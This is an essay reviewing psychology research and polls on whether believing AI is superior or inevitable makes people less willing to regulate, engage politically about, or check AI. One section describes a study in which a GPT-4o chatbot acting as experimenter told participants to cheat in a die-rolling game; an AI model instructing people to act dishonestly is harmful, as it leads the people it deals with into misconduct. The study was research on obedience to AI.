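# Does believing that AI is superior make people less willing to govern and oversee it?

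## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a good deal of the writing, coding, translating and diagnosing that once required a trained person. Legislatures regulate the companies that build it, citizens press legislatures to act, and users decide how closely to check its output. These forms of control take effort, and people seldom make an effort they think is pointless.

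One worry is that people may give up on controlling AI if they come to think that it outperforms humans or that nothing can stop it. But people who think AI is more capable than they are may instead want stricter control over it. To test which view is right, we need to state the claim more precisely.

### The chain from belief to withdrawal

The worry involves several causal steps. A person first comes to think that AI does important mental work better than people do. She then concludes either that her own abilities no longer matter or that AI will develop the same way whatever anyone decides. Either conclusion leads her to think action is useless. As a result, she stops supporting regulation, keeps out of the politics of AI, or accepts AI output without checking it.

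The effect of a belief gets weaker at each step in a chain like this. Suppose each of the three links has a standardised effect of 0.3, meaning that a rise of one standard deviation at one step moves the next by 0.3 of a standard deviation. Most social psychologists would consider that a respectable effect. If the effects multiply, and the belief affects the outcome only through this chain, the overall effect is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027. A survey would need more than 10,000 respondents to detect it reliably. A large effect of belief in AI superiority on voting, for example, would therefore require very strong links or a route that skips some of them.

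Believing that an AI is superior may lead people to check it less without making them feel obsolete or helpless. Someone who thinks an AI is more accurate than she is may see checking as a waste of time, much as few people redo a calculator's sums by hand. A fall in checking is therefore weak evidence that despair plays a part, though it matters a great deal in its own right.

Withdrawal can show up in support for rules, political engagement or oversight effort, and a finding about one is a poor guide to the others. Support for rules is agreement, usually in a survey, that government should regulate or restrain AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures it by asking people to rate their agreement that "AI requires regulation" on a seven-point scale. Someone who thinks regulation is hopeless can still strongly agree that AI requires it, so such a question may fail to detect fatalism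 at all. Political engagement means acting on AI policy or being willing to, for example by discussing it, signing a petition, protesting or voting. Oversight effort is the time and care a person spends checking an AI's output before accepting it. When that effort lapses, the danger is automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output instead of checking it themselves, even when the machine is wrong.

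### Beliefs that come apart

Belief in AI superiority here means the belief that AI does, or soon will do, important mental work better than people. Someone can hold this belief without feeling helpless to control AI. Chess engines have beaten the best human players for decades, and nobody expects people to catch up, but tournament organisers still forbid players to consult them. Similarly, a patient can think that an AI reads X-rays better than her doctor and that parliament could restrict its use next year.

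Perceived obsolescence is the more personal feeling that one's own skills, or human abilities in general, no longer matter because AI has them. A translator may feel this strongly and join a campaign because of it, while a plumber who rates AI just as highly may not feel it at all.

An inevitability belief is the belief that AI will develop and spread in a set way whatever people decide. A person can hold it without admiring the technology. An office worker, for example, may find chatbots mediocre and still expect every employer to install them. Fatalism is the stronger belief that nothing one does, alone or with others, can change the outcome. The difference matters for regulation because a person can be certain that AI will arrive and still think people can influence the terms. In 1960, for example, people expected cars to stay, which was a reason to want seat belts. Researchers have described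 "AI resignation" among German school students, a mood close to fatalism in which AI seems overpowering and the future closed off.

Survey questions often don't separate the belief that AI is superior from the belief that it is inevitable. If a study finds that people who call AI "unstoppable" want less regulation, that is evidence about belief in inevitability, but it doesn't show what people who only think AI is superior would want.

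### Technological determinism

The idea that technology takes its own course is much older than AI, and scholars call it technological determinism. Middlebury's *Technological Determinism*, a reference entry, divides it into two claims: that technology develops along a predictable path beyond cultural or political influence, and that it then organises society in ways that further its own development. A person can hold either claim without the other, and only the first rules out governing the technology itself.

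The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the doctrine one of its bleakest forms in *The Technological Society* (English translation 1964). By "technique" he meant efficient methods of every kind, including administration and propaganda as well as machines. He argued that technique had become autonomous, meaning that once a more efficient method exists, people no longer really choose whether to adopt it. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, treated this as a political question in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He described "reverse adaptation", in which people trim their goals to fit the means they already have. Ellul saw something close to a law, but Winner thought much of the process was drift, which people could in principle correct.

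Dotson (2015), writing in science and technology studies, credits Winner with the first analysis of the political implications of technological determinism. Dotson examines how citizens come to believe that certain technologies are obligatory or unavoidable, and how that belief obstructs democratic control. The claim about AI develops directly from this argument. However, Dotson is explaining how democracies fail, and does not measure how much less people do to control a technology when they hold this belief.

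Critics of determinism dispute its account of history. EBSCO's *Technological determinism* summarises their argument that although society may reorganise itself around a technology, its wants and demands drive the technology's development in the first place, as when companies develop drugs because people want treatment. Smartphones are a recent example in the critics' favour. According to Fast Company Middle East, they came to seem a fact of life over some fifteen years, until evidence of harm to teenagers emerged and school districts across the United States began to ban them. Many people presumably believed phones were inevitable, but that belief did not prevent the bans.

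The claim about AI does not depend on which side of this argument is right. If enough people act on the belief that AI is unstoppable, they could make AI harder to stop, even if the belief is mistaken.

### When people think their efforts count

Bandura (1982), in *Self-Efficacy Mechanism in Human Agency*, distinguished two reasons people give up. They may doubt that they can do what a situation requires, which he called low self-efficacy, or they may trust their abilities but expect no result because the world around them is unresponsive or hostile. Perceived obsolescence, if it has any effect, weakens people's sense of their own ability, whereas a belief in inevitability weakens their expectation of results.

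On Bandura's account, what people do depends on both their belief in their own abilities and how responsive their environment is. People who believe they are capable act with assurance in a responsive environment, but in an unresponsive one they tend to become resentful, protest and work together to change it. People who doubt themselves become apathetic and resigned when they see that nobody else's efforts achieve anything either. If people like them succeed, they are more likely to become despondent and blame themselves. So a citizen who thinks that government ignores the public on AI may become more active if she still thinks pressure can work, and the claim holds only if she loses that confidence as well.

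Bandura reports a finding close to the claim's starting point. In laboratory studies by Miller and associates, people whom the researchers led to believe that they had superior coping ability dealt with threats themselves, while those who believed themselves less skilled readily yielded control to someone else. Bandura calls this proxy control, in which people gain protection and give up the work and worry of control, but come to depend on another's competence and goodwill. An AI could easily fill the role of the more skilled partner. The result applies most naturally to oversight effort, where a user does compare her skill with the AI's. It applies poorly to politics, because self-efficacy concerns particular tasks, and an accountant whom an AI outperforms at tax returns is no less able to vote.

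Politics depends more on collective efficacy, the belief that people acting together can bring about a result. Bandura thought modern technology weakens this belief. Most people, he wrote, neither understand the complex technologies that regulate their lives nor believe they can do much to influence them, and they grudgingly hand control to specialists and officials. He cited no experiment for this. He had better evidence for a related claim, that hopelessness does not make people militant. In several studies of activism, people with a stronger sense of efficacy were more disposed to take part. He acknowledged that those studies used crude, general measures of efficacy. They were also correlational, so taking part may have produced some of the confidence.

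### The rival prediction: a stronger AI looks more dangerous

On a rival view, belief in AI superiority can make people see AI as a threat, and people who feel threatened often ask for rules. The step from power to threat has some experimental support. *Suspicious of AI?* (2025) reports experiments that varied how autonomous an AI appeared, including two with 400 participants each and one in the United States and China. Higher autonomy increased belief in conspiracy theories about AI, and in most cases perceived threat to society accounted for the effect. But autonomy is not the same as superiority, and belief in a conspiracy theory doesn't show which policies someone prefers. Someone who thinks a hidden group runs AI might want strict rules or might distrust the rule-makers too.

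*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) addresses the step from seeing AI as a threat to supporting rules for it. It proposes a model in which perceived risk and trust predict support for regulation, and examines the model with a 2023 survey of 1,099 people in the United States. A survey of this kind can show that worry and support go together, but not that making people more worried would make them more supportive.

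People can fear a harm and also think it futile to act against it, and the communication researcher Kim Witte built a theory around that combination. She introduced the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* to explain why some frightening messages fail. As Witte (1995) describes it in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, a person first appraises the threat, judging how severe the harm is and how likely they are to suffer it. If the threat seems trivial, they stop there and do nothing. If it seems serious, they appraise efficacy, judging whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. Perceived threat determines how strongly they respond, while perceived efficacy determines what kind of response they make. They try to control the danger as long as perceived efficacy outweighs perceived threat. Once threat outweighs efficacy,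 which Witte calls the critical point, they turn to controlling their fear through denial, avoidance or anger at the message.

If this model applies to AI and efficacy is held at a middling level, the wish to restrain AI would grow as AI comes to look more powerful, then collapse past the critical point. The worry about withdrawal and its rival would then both be right, either about people with different amounts of confidence or about the same people at different times. But the model can accommodate either a rise or a fall in support, because a researcher can place the sample below the critical point in the first case and above it in the second. Only studies that measure efficacy separately can show that the model is wrong about AI.

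People can also withdraw because they do not feel threatened. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Testing for it was cheap and simple, but most of the public ignored it because they did not feel at risk. People who think AI is both superior and benign might similarly ignore regulation because they are content. A poll that records only their lack of interest cannot distinguish them from people in despair, and the two groups would need opposite messages.

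Borrowing the model raises two further difficulties. First, Witte's recommended actions, such as wearing sunscreen or using condoms, can be taken alone, but no one regulates AI alone, so the relevant efficacy is collective. Second, Witte counts angry protest by people who live beside a nuclear reactor as fear control, a way of coping with emotion instead of danger. Bandura would expect protest from people who still believe in their own power. Bandura's classification is more useful for studying political engagement, since protesters have not given up on control.

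Evidence for the predicted collapse is thin. None of the model's twelve propositions has unequivocal empirical support. Dolores Albarracin and colleagues pooled 127 articles on fear appeals, covering 248 samples and over 27,000 people, and identified no circumstances in which such messages backfire, as the University of Illinois reported in *There is something to fear* (2015). That favours the rival prediction, at least for attitudes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but the only study that measured behaviour found that the fear appeal made no difference to vaccine uptake. People frightened of AI might well support rules in a survey and do nothing further about them.

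### Learning to like what seems certain

People may also stop resisting an outcome because they have begun to approve of it. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested this in the week before the 2000 American presidential election. They gave 288 people one of five forecasts, credited to experts, ranging from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush. Republicans rated a Gore presidency as more desirable when it seemed more likely. Democrats did the same for Bush, though that trend fell just short of statistical significance. Partisans on both sides also rated their own candidate less favourably as his chances fell, while the ratings of people without a party hardly changed. In a second study, 203 Stanford students read that a change in tuition fees had a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of happening.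 They liked a large change more when it was more likely, even if it was an increase, but likelihood had no such effect for small changes.

A belief that AI is inevitable might work like this, and most strongly on people with something at stake. But two later experiments suggest that the outcome has to seem certain. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) told some of 76 undergraduates that lower city speed limits would definitely come into force, and told others that the limits depended on a vote that would probably pass. Compared with students who read about no such plan, the first group liked the limits more and the second liked them less. The effects came from frequent drivers. The second experiment asked 258 American adults about a ban on using a phone while driving. They valued that freedom less when the ban was certain to take effect, and more when there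 was even a small chance that it wouldn't. Neither effect appeared when the ban applied to India.

Kay and colleagues found that approval rose steadily as an outcome became more likely, even when it was far from certain, whereas Laurin and colleagues found that people resisted a restriction that was very likely but not certain. The difference may be that a threat to a freedom tends to provoke people in a way that an election forecast does not. If so, telling people that "AI will very probably take your job" could create more resistance than it removes, and only a message that presented the loss as certain would produce acceptance.

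Acceptance also grows once a change takes effect. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) reports three field studies, one of them preregistered (its design and analysis plan were filed in advance). San Franciscans surveyed just after a ban on the sale of plastic water bottles took effect viewed it more favourably than those surveyed just before. Ontario smokers lowered their estimates of how much they had smoked in certain places after a law banned smoking there (Association for Psychological Science, *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*). Americans, including those who had preferred another candidate, grew more favourable to Donald Trump's presidency within three days of his inauguration.

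Two of those three changes were rules, so the same psychology that might reconcile people to AI might also reconcile them to its regulation once a law is in force. The strength of the effect is uncertain in both cases. The 2012 experiments were small, and the size of the shift varies by issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, while the ruling on same-sex marriage moved attitudes less. Kay and colleagues also drew on cognitive dissonance, the theory that people adjust their attitudes to escape inconsistency. *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that work in 39 laboratories has since cast doubt on one of the theory's standard tests. All these studies measured how people felt about an outcome or remembered their habits,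 but not whether they stopped trying to change the outcome.

### What would count as evidence

The best test would change the belief in AI superiority, or in inevitability, for a randomly chosen group and then compare each outcome with that of a control group. It would also measure efficacy and threat, to distinguish despair from contentment. Most existing studies change a related belief instead, for example by telling people that AI will replace jobs. Their results apply to this claim only to the extent that the two beliefs are similar. A study that finds no difference counts against the claim only if it was large enough to detect a modest difference.

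| Outcome | Result that would support the claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Support for rules | People who come to think AI superior or unstoppable agree less that government should regulate it | Their agreement stays level or rises |
| Political engagement | They discuss, petition, protest or vote on AI less, and their belief in collective action falls too | They do as much as before, or more |
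| Oversight effort | They check less than the AI's real accuracy justifies, and accept more of its errors | They check as carefully as before, or cut back only where the AI is in fact reliable |

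## Measuring what people believe about AI and themselves

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that about half of Americans who use chatbots think chatbots are smarter than themselves, and that most Americans feel they have little control over AI. Neither figure measures how many people have given up hope of controlling AI. To measure that, pollsters need to ask separate questions about superiority, obsolescence, inevitability and powerlessness. Powerlessness is milder than fatalism, because people who feel they have little control over AI now can still hope to gain some.

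### Smarter, but at what?

The most direct measure of belief in AI superiority comes from *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025), a report by the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina. On 21–23 January 2025, the center's polling firm surveyed 500 American adults who used large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When asked how smart the LLMs they used were compared with themselves, 26 per cent chose "a lot smarter than you are" and 23 per cent chose "a little smarter". Eighteen per cent thought the model was about as smart as they were, 20 per cent thought it was less smart and 14 per cent didn't know.

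Only chatbot users were asked, and they made up 52 per cent of American adults at the time. So about a quarter of all American adults used a chatbot and thought it was smarter than they were. That share may well be higher now, because the models have improved a great deal since January 2025.

People can interpret "smarter" in different ways. Someone may mean only that ChatGPT knows more facts than she does, which is also true of a good encyclopedia. People are much less impressed when asked about AI's judgement. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 American adults online in October 2025. Only 22.3 per cent agreed that generative AI systems "can make the right decisions without human supervision", and 52.8 per cent disagreed. About a quarter thought such systems can tell true from false. One of the two samples contains only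 users, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Someone who thinks a chatbot is clever but unreliable has good reason to keep checking it.

In a random half of the Elon sample (261 people), 53 per cent thought it very or somewhat likely that within a decade AI models would "surpass human intelligence in the most important ways", and 55 per cent thought it likely that the models would "be controlled by human beings and responsive to human needs". These shares add up to 108 per cent, so at least 8 per cent must have expected both, and as many as 53 per cent may have. The published totals don't show the actual overlap, and with a margin of error of seven points even the minimum is uncertain. A table crossing the two answers would show how often people who expect AI to surpass human intelligence also expect humans to lose control of it.

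### Other people's skills and one's own

People give gloomy answers when asked about human abilities in general. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Methodology and topline findings* (2025) reports a July 2025 poll of 1,005 American adults on how AI would change people by 2035. Forty-three per cent expected more negative than positive change in people's "confidence in their own native abilities", and 17 per cent expected the reverse. For "individual agency, the ability to act independently in the world", the figures were 49 and 11 per cent. Pollsters asked how "the coming Humanity-Plus-AI future" would affect people, so anyone who doubted that this future was coming could only answer that little would change or that they didn't know.

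The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, found similar pessimism in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025). In June 2025 it asked 5,023 adults how the increased use of AI would affect several of people's abilities. Fifty-three per cent said it would make people worse at thinking creatively, and 16 per cent said better. For solving problems, 38 per cent said worse and 29 per cent said better.

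Thinking that AI will weaken human skills is different from thinking that those skills no longer matter. A parent who worries that chatbots will stop her son learning to write presumably still thinks writing is worth learning. When Kennedy and colleagues asked people who rated AI's risks as high to explain why, the most common answer was that AI weakens human skills and connections, which sounds like a reason to restrain AI.

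People are more positive about how AI affects them personally. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that about one in five said chatbots helped their creativity, while 11 per cent said chatbots hurt it. Thirty per cent said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5 per cent said chatbots hurt it. About half of adults never use a chatbot, so the shares among users are presumably about twice as high. Among the users in Elon's January 2025 survey, 45 per cent said LLMs had improved their problem-solving skills and 7 per cent said LLMs had worsened them. But a third of one half-sample said they had felt themselves becoming too dependent on the model instead of thinking things through.

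The same gap appears in judgements of risk. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 48.6 per cent rated AI's risk to society in the top two of five categories, but only 24.1 per cent rated the risk to themselves that high. A poll about "people" or "society" therefore probably overstates how many people feel obsolete themselves.

None of these questions quite measures perceived obsolescence, even the personal ones. A copywriter who produces twice as many articles with a chatbot may say that it helps her productivity and also suspect that her employer could do without her. Questions about the future of jobs come a little closer. A CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,064 American adults in May 2026 found that most people, young and old, expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, though the young were somewhat less likely to expect it (CBS News, 2026). But people can expect fewer jobs overall without fearing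 for their own.

### Little control, and a wish for more

To measure powerlessness, Pew mainly asks people how much control they think they have in whether AI is used in their lives. In June 2025, 13 per cent said a great deal or quite a bit, 30 per cent said some, and 57 per cent said not too much or none. Kennedy and colleagues also asked whether people would like more control over how AI is used in their lives. Sixty-one per cent said yes, up from 55 per cent in 2024, and 17 per cent were comfortable with the control they had.

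A majority of Pew's respondents want more control over AI, so most haven't lost interest in having it. Some of them may think they can't get it, but Pew's question doesn't distinguish them from people who think it would just be difficult.

Feeling powerless over AI also has little to do with feeling inferior to it. Pew Research Center's *Artificial intelligence in daily life* (2025) reports that hardly any AI experts or American adults in general feel they have much control over AI in their own lives. Experts understand the technology better than almost anyone, so ignorance is unlikely to be the reason. They may in fact have little control. Employers, banks and search engines adopt AI without asking each user, and six in ten Americans now read the AI summaries above search results.

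Personal control is also the wrong kind of control to measure when studying politics, which depends more on collective efficacy. To measure that, researchers could ask whether people acting together could change how companies build or use AI. Pew's question on confidence in the government to regulate AI comes closer, but the answers shift with the party in power. Between 2024 and 2026, lack of confidence rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by nine among Republicans. Beliefs about what AI makes possible would probably not move in opposite directions like that, so many respondents were probably judging the administration.

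### Whether anyone could stop it

Polls offer less evidence on whether people believe AI's advance is inevitable. About two-thirds of the people Gottfried and colleagues surveyed in 2026 said AI was advancing too quickly, and only 2 per cent said too slowly. But people could say "too quickly" whether or not they think anyone could slow AI down.

A poll by the science news site Live Science is more relevant. *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reports the views of more than 1,700 readers, who, according to the headline, believe it is too late to stop AI's progression. Yet 46 per cent of them said that we must stop AI development now because the threat is too great. Readers chose whether to take part, so the poll can't show how common either view is among the public. It does illustrate how easily people can confuse whether AI should be stopped with whether it can be. A reader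 who wants AI stopped may think this is still possible, or may want it without expecting it to happen.

*Risk Denial in the Age of AI* (Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson, 2026) reports interviews with a convenience sample of 13 people from fields including finance, technology and public administration. Many felt powerless and saw the rise of AI as inevitable and beyond individual control, and the paper describes a theme of "resigned acceptance". The need for regulation was another main theme. The researchers used alarming scenarios, including a massive cyberattack, to provoke strong reactions, and 13 interviews can't establish how often resignation and support for rules go together. Still, the findings are a reason not to assume that anyone who calls AI inevitable has stopped wanting rules for it.

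### Why "AI is here to stay" is a poor question

A pollster who asked only whether people agree that "AI is here to stay" would save space but couldn't tell which of the four beliefs that matter they hold. Most people would probably agree with the statement, and they could do so while rejecting any of the four, as the table shows. The table's middle column gives examples of statements for measuring each belief separately.

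| Belief | A statement that isolates it | Someone who rejects it but says "AI is here to stay" |
|---|---|---|
| AI superiority | "AI does, or soon will do, most important mental work better than people." | An editor who finds chatbots careless but expects publishers to keep buying them |
| Perceived obsolescence | "Because of what AI can do, my own skills matter less than they used to." | A nurse who expects AI on every ward and thinks patients will still need her |
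| Inevitability | "AI will develop in the same way whatever governments and citizens decide." | An engineer who thinks AI will last, as air travel has, but that safety law will shape it |
| Powerlessness | "Even if people like me acted together, we could not affect how AI is used." | A union member who expects AI at work and expects her union to win limits on it |

The powerlessness statement mentions acting together because people who feel they have no control on their own may still trust a union or a parliament. A researcher studying whether people check a chatbot's answers would need a more personal version.

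Combining different beliefs in one measure can hide a real effect. In an invented group of 100 people, 80 agree that AI is here to stay. Twenty of those 80 are fatalists, and 8 of the 20 (40 per cent) support strict rules. Of the other 60, 48 (80 per cent) support them. Overall, 56 of the 80 who agree support strict rules, or 70 per cent. If 14 of the 20 who disagree also support strict rules, their figure is 70 per cent too. A pollster comparing the two groups would conclude that believing AI is here to stay makes no difference, even though the fatalists are half as likely to support strict rules as the others who agree.

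Separate questions help only if people distinguish the beliefs, and research on a related subject suggests that they can. Chen, Slade and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Loss of Autonomy and Personal Control*, developed separate scales for the feelings that autonomous technology takes away a person's autonomy and that it takes away personal control. Earlier research had tended to treat the two as one. Loss of autonomy mattered more when technology took over shopping, which people find personally meaningful, and loss of control mattered more when it took over driving, a difference that a single scale would have obscured.

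### Resignation among German students

The fullest description of something like fatalism about AI comes from workshops that researchers held in German classrooms in 2024 and 2025. Students aged 15 to 18 discussed subjects such as social media, data protection and the stories people tell about AI, and repeatedly said that they had little influence and little hope for the future. *When the Future Feels Foreclosed* (Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff, 2026) calls this "AI resignation" and argues that it arises when young people encounter AI everywhere and hear that it is inevitable.

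They trace the feeling to four conflicts in students' lives. Students enjoy social media and chatbots but notice that they depend on them, and leaving would hurt their social lives. ChatGPT makes homework easy but makes students doubt that they are learning, and one said "I think we're all just getting dumber". Students set limits on their screen time, then switch the limits off and blame themselves. They also have ambitions that AI seems to threaten. An eleventh grader had always wanted to be an architect but was no longer sure, because "AI will probably be able to do that soon anyways".

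The would-be architect's reasoning closely follows the early steps of the chain, from believing that AI will soon be able to do the work to doubting whether to learn it. But that doubt is about a career, and a teenager who gives up on architecture might still vote for strict AI laws. The screen-time example is more about phones and apps designed to hold attention than about AI's abilities. So AI resignation, as described, combines perceived obsolescence, inevitability and powerlessness with some frustration about social media.

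The concept grew out of "digital resignation", a term Draper and Turow used in 2019 in research on online privacy for wanting to control one's personal data but seeing no way to do so. They regarded it as a rational response to companies that hold nearly all the power, rather than as ignorance or weakness. Siebold and colleagues extend the idea from data to a person's whole outlook on knowledge, work and the future. Pew's figures fit the older idea fairly well, since many Americans want more control over AI and most have little. But digital resignation also requires people to think that control is out of reach, and Pew did not ask about that.

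The workshops can't show how common AI resignation is, because the researchers did not draw a random sample, and discussing data surveillance and predictions about people's behaviour may itself have darkened the mood. The researchers present resignation as a product of social and technical conditions, and explicitly not as a private psychological state, which makes it awkward to turn into a survey question. They argue that resignation weakens political resistance, such as demands for stricter regulation, but this is an interpretation, and they don't compare how resigned and hopeful students act. They also cite German surveys in which young people are more politically engaged than earlier generations, even though they see few chances to shape the future.

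### A scale for obeying AI

The Obedience to AI Scale, introduced in *When Humans Obey AI*, is a more conventional psychological measure of a related tendency. Its ten items assess how far people regard AI as a legitimate authority and how far they defer to its instructions. Its developers tested it in six studies with 972 people in total, and also tested whether scores stayed stable over a week. Answers to the items agreed closely with one another (a reliability of 0.93, where 1 is the maximum).

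In the last study, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as the experimenter and told participants to cheat in a die-rolling game. People who scored higher on the scale behaved more dishonestly. Few measures of attitudes to AI have been linked to behaviour in this way. However, people can usually earn more in such games by misreporting their rolls, so a participant who cheats on instruction may be obedient or may just welcome the excuse. The scale's developers propose two routes to obedience, one through conformity and submission and the other through dominance and exploitation. Higher scorers also showed more of the "Dark Triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness).

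Obedience to an AI doesn't measure belief in its superiority. A person may follow its instructions because she thinks it knows better, because her employer requires it, or because the instructions suit her. People who scored higher on the obedience scale also reported less critical thinking when they used AI, which is the scale's closest link to oversight effort. But this is a correlation, and people who dislike checking things may be more willing to obey.

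### Does contact with AI change how people see themselves?

For the chain to work, thinking that AI is capable must make people doubt themselves or their power to act. Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, ran three experiments in Italy relevant to this step. They randomly assigned people to have a job application assessed by either an AI or a human recruiter. In the first two experiments, with 128 and 225 participants, people only imagined applying. In the third, 218 people had an online chat interview of about 40 minutes with either a commercial recruiting chatbot or a research assistant who followed the same script. All of them then learned that they had not got the job.

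People assessed by the AI reported lower self-efficacy in all three experiments. On a seven-point scale, they averaged 4.00 against 4.65 in the first, 4.01 against 4.57 in the second and 3.92 against 4.30 in the third. The gap shrank from about two-thirds of a standard deviation with an imagined interview to about one-third with a real one. Their belief in personal free will was also lower in all three, by 0.3 to 0.7 points. In the second experiment, half the participants learned that they had got the job, but this made no significant difference to either measure.

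The effect is consistent, but AI's abilities may not be the cause. The researchers measured self-efficacy with statements about the interview, such as "I would be in control of the events", so the answers reflect powerlessness in that situation more than doubt in one's skills. In the imagined versions, applicants to the AI uploaded a CV and a video, while the others had a conversation. Applicants to the AI may have felt less in control because they had no one to talk to. The chat experiment largely removes this problem, but the researchers excluded 62 of its 281 original participants for failing checks on what kind of recruiter they had faced. Exclusions made after the interview can leave the two groups less alike than random assignment made them.

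In none of the experiments did the researchers tell people that AI was better than they were. The AI evaluated applicants rather than competing with them, and an applicant can resent that power without admiring the AI's intelligence. In the second and third experiments, Gabbiadini and colleagues also measured attitudes to AI beforehand, for example by asking whether an algorithm's results "provide security". People with more favourable attitudes reported higher self-efficacy, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.34. If thinking well of AI made people feel less capable, the correlations should have been negative. But trusting AI is not the same as believing it is superior, and confident people may simply be more relaxed about new technology.

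In the chat experiment, people who faced the AI recruiter also saw AI as more of a threat to jobs and safety, with an average rating of 4.34 on a seven-point scale, against 3.93 in the comparison group. They were not significantly more likely to see it as a threat to what makes humans distinctive. The interview weakened people's sense of control but also made AI seem more dangerous, and on the rival view, seeing AI as dangerous could make them want stricter rules. The researchers did not ask about regulation, so the experiment can't show which effect would have been stronger.

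## Reading the polls on regulation

Polls give little sign that people give up on controlling AI as it becomes more capable. If they did, support for regulation should have fallen in recent years, and people who think AI is powerful should want weaker rules than everyone else. Support has instead held steady or risen, and it is highest among people who expect AI to do serious harm. It is lower among people who like or trust AI, but they seem more content than despairing. However, most pollsters ask about AI's risks, benefits or speed, not its superiority, and support could have fallen among a minority of fatalists without showing in the totals.

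### How many people want stricter rules

Between two-thirds and three-quarters of Americans tell pollsters they want more regulation of AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In the later one, from 16 June to 19 July 2026, 68 per cent of 1,320 adults said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 22 per cent said about the right amount and 8 per cent said too much. YouGov (2026), a polling company, asked 1,099 adult citizens at the start of April whether they wanted more or less regulation of AI. Forty-eight per cent wanted much more, 27 per cent somewhat more and 4 per cent less.

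Support for regulation is lower when the question mentions a drawback. In an online survey in July 2026, researchers at Rutgers University asked 5,154 adults to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation. According to *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59 per cent chose strict regulation and 25 per cent chose minimal.

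Support for regulation is higher when the question names only a goal. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a late-September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Someone who opposes every AI bill in Congress could agree with that, and so could someone who is fatalistic about AI. The article quotes a Minnesota truck driver who fears losing his job to self-driving lorries and says of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", but he may well have told the pollsters that human control was extremely important.

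Answers about whether the government has done enough partly reflect what people think of the administration, as do answers to Pew's question on confidence in the government. Two-thirds of AP-NORC's respondents disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. If Congress passed a strict law, fewer people would say "too little", even if they wanted AI controlled as much as before.

Pollsters also ask whether AI is moving too fast. Hendrix (2026) compared five national polls from 2026 in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, written for the website Tech Policy Press.

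| Pollster | Dates and sample | Choices offered | Share wanting slower AI | Democrats / Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster | 77% (30% stop, 47% slow down) | Not published |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October, 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 71% | 82% / 59% |
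| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast, not fast enough or about right | 64% | 76% / 54% |
| Fox News | 23–26 January, 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI is moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 59% | 64% / 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Companies should stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up | 55% (12% stop, 43% slow down) | 68% / 41% |

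Quinnipiac and CBS News polled on the same topic about a week apart, and their results differ by 22 points. The wording probably explains much of the gap. Quinnipiac's first two answer options included a reason for restraint and a point at which it would end, while CBS News asked only about speed. When results differ this much between questions, a trend is believable only if the pollster asked the same question each time.

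### Support has not fallen

Two American pollsters have each repeated a question about regulation. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, in which 74 per cent said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 per cent in April 2025. If the earlier poll was about as large, the margin of error on the difference is nearly five points, so chance could account for much of the rise, though it is very unlikely that the share actually fell.

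In Annenberg's surveys, the share saying "too little" rose from 65 per cent in February and March 2026 to 68 per cent in June and July. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2. Annenberg also interviewed 1,241 of the same people both times, which removes chance differences between samples. Among them the rise was 3.4 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 7.1. Neither rise is statistically significant. Opposition to local data centres grew by 12 points over the same four months, so people's views on AI were not fixed.

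British figures have risen more. *Artificial intelligence* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the British Social Attitudes report, reports that 72 per cent of respondents chose laws and regulations when asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in 2023. The question is about comfort, so it measures support for rules only indirectly.

In the year between Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people expecting AI to reduce job opportunities also rose, from 56 to 70 per cent. The share of workers worried that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21 to 30 per cent. This worry is fairly close to perceived obsolescence, and it grew without any fall in support for regulation. But we can't tell from national totals whether the people who became worried were the ones who wanted more rules.

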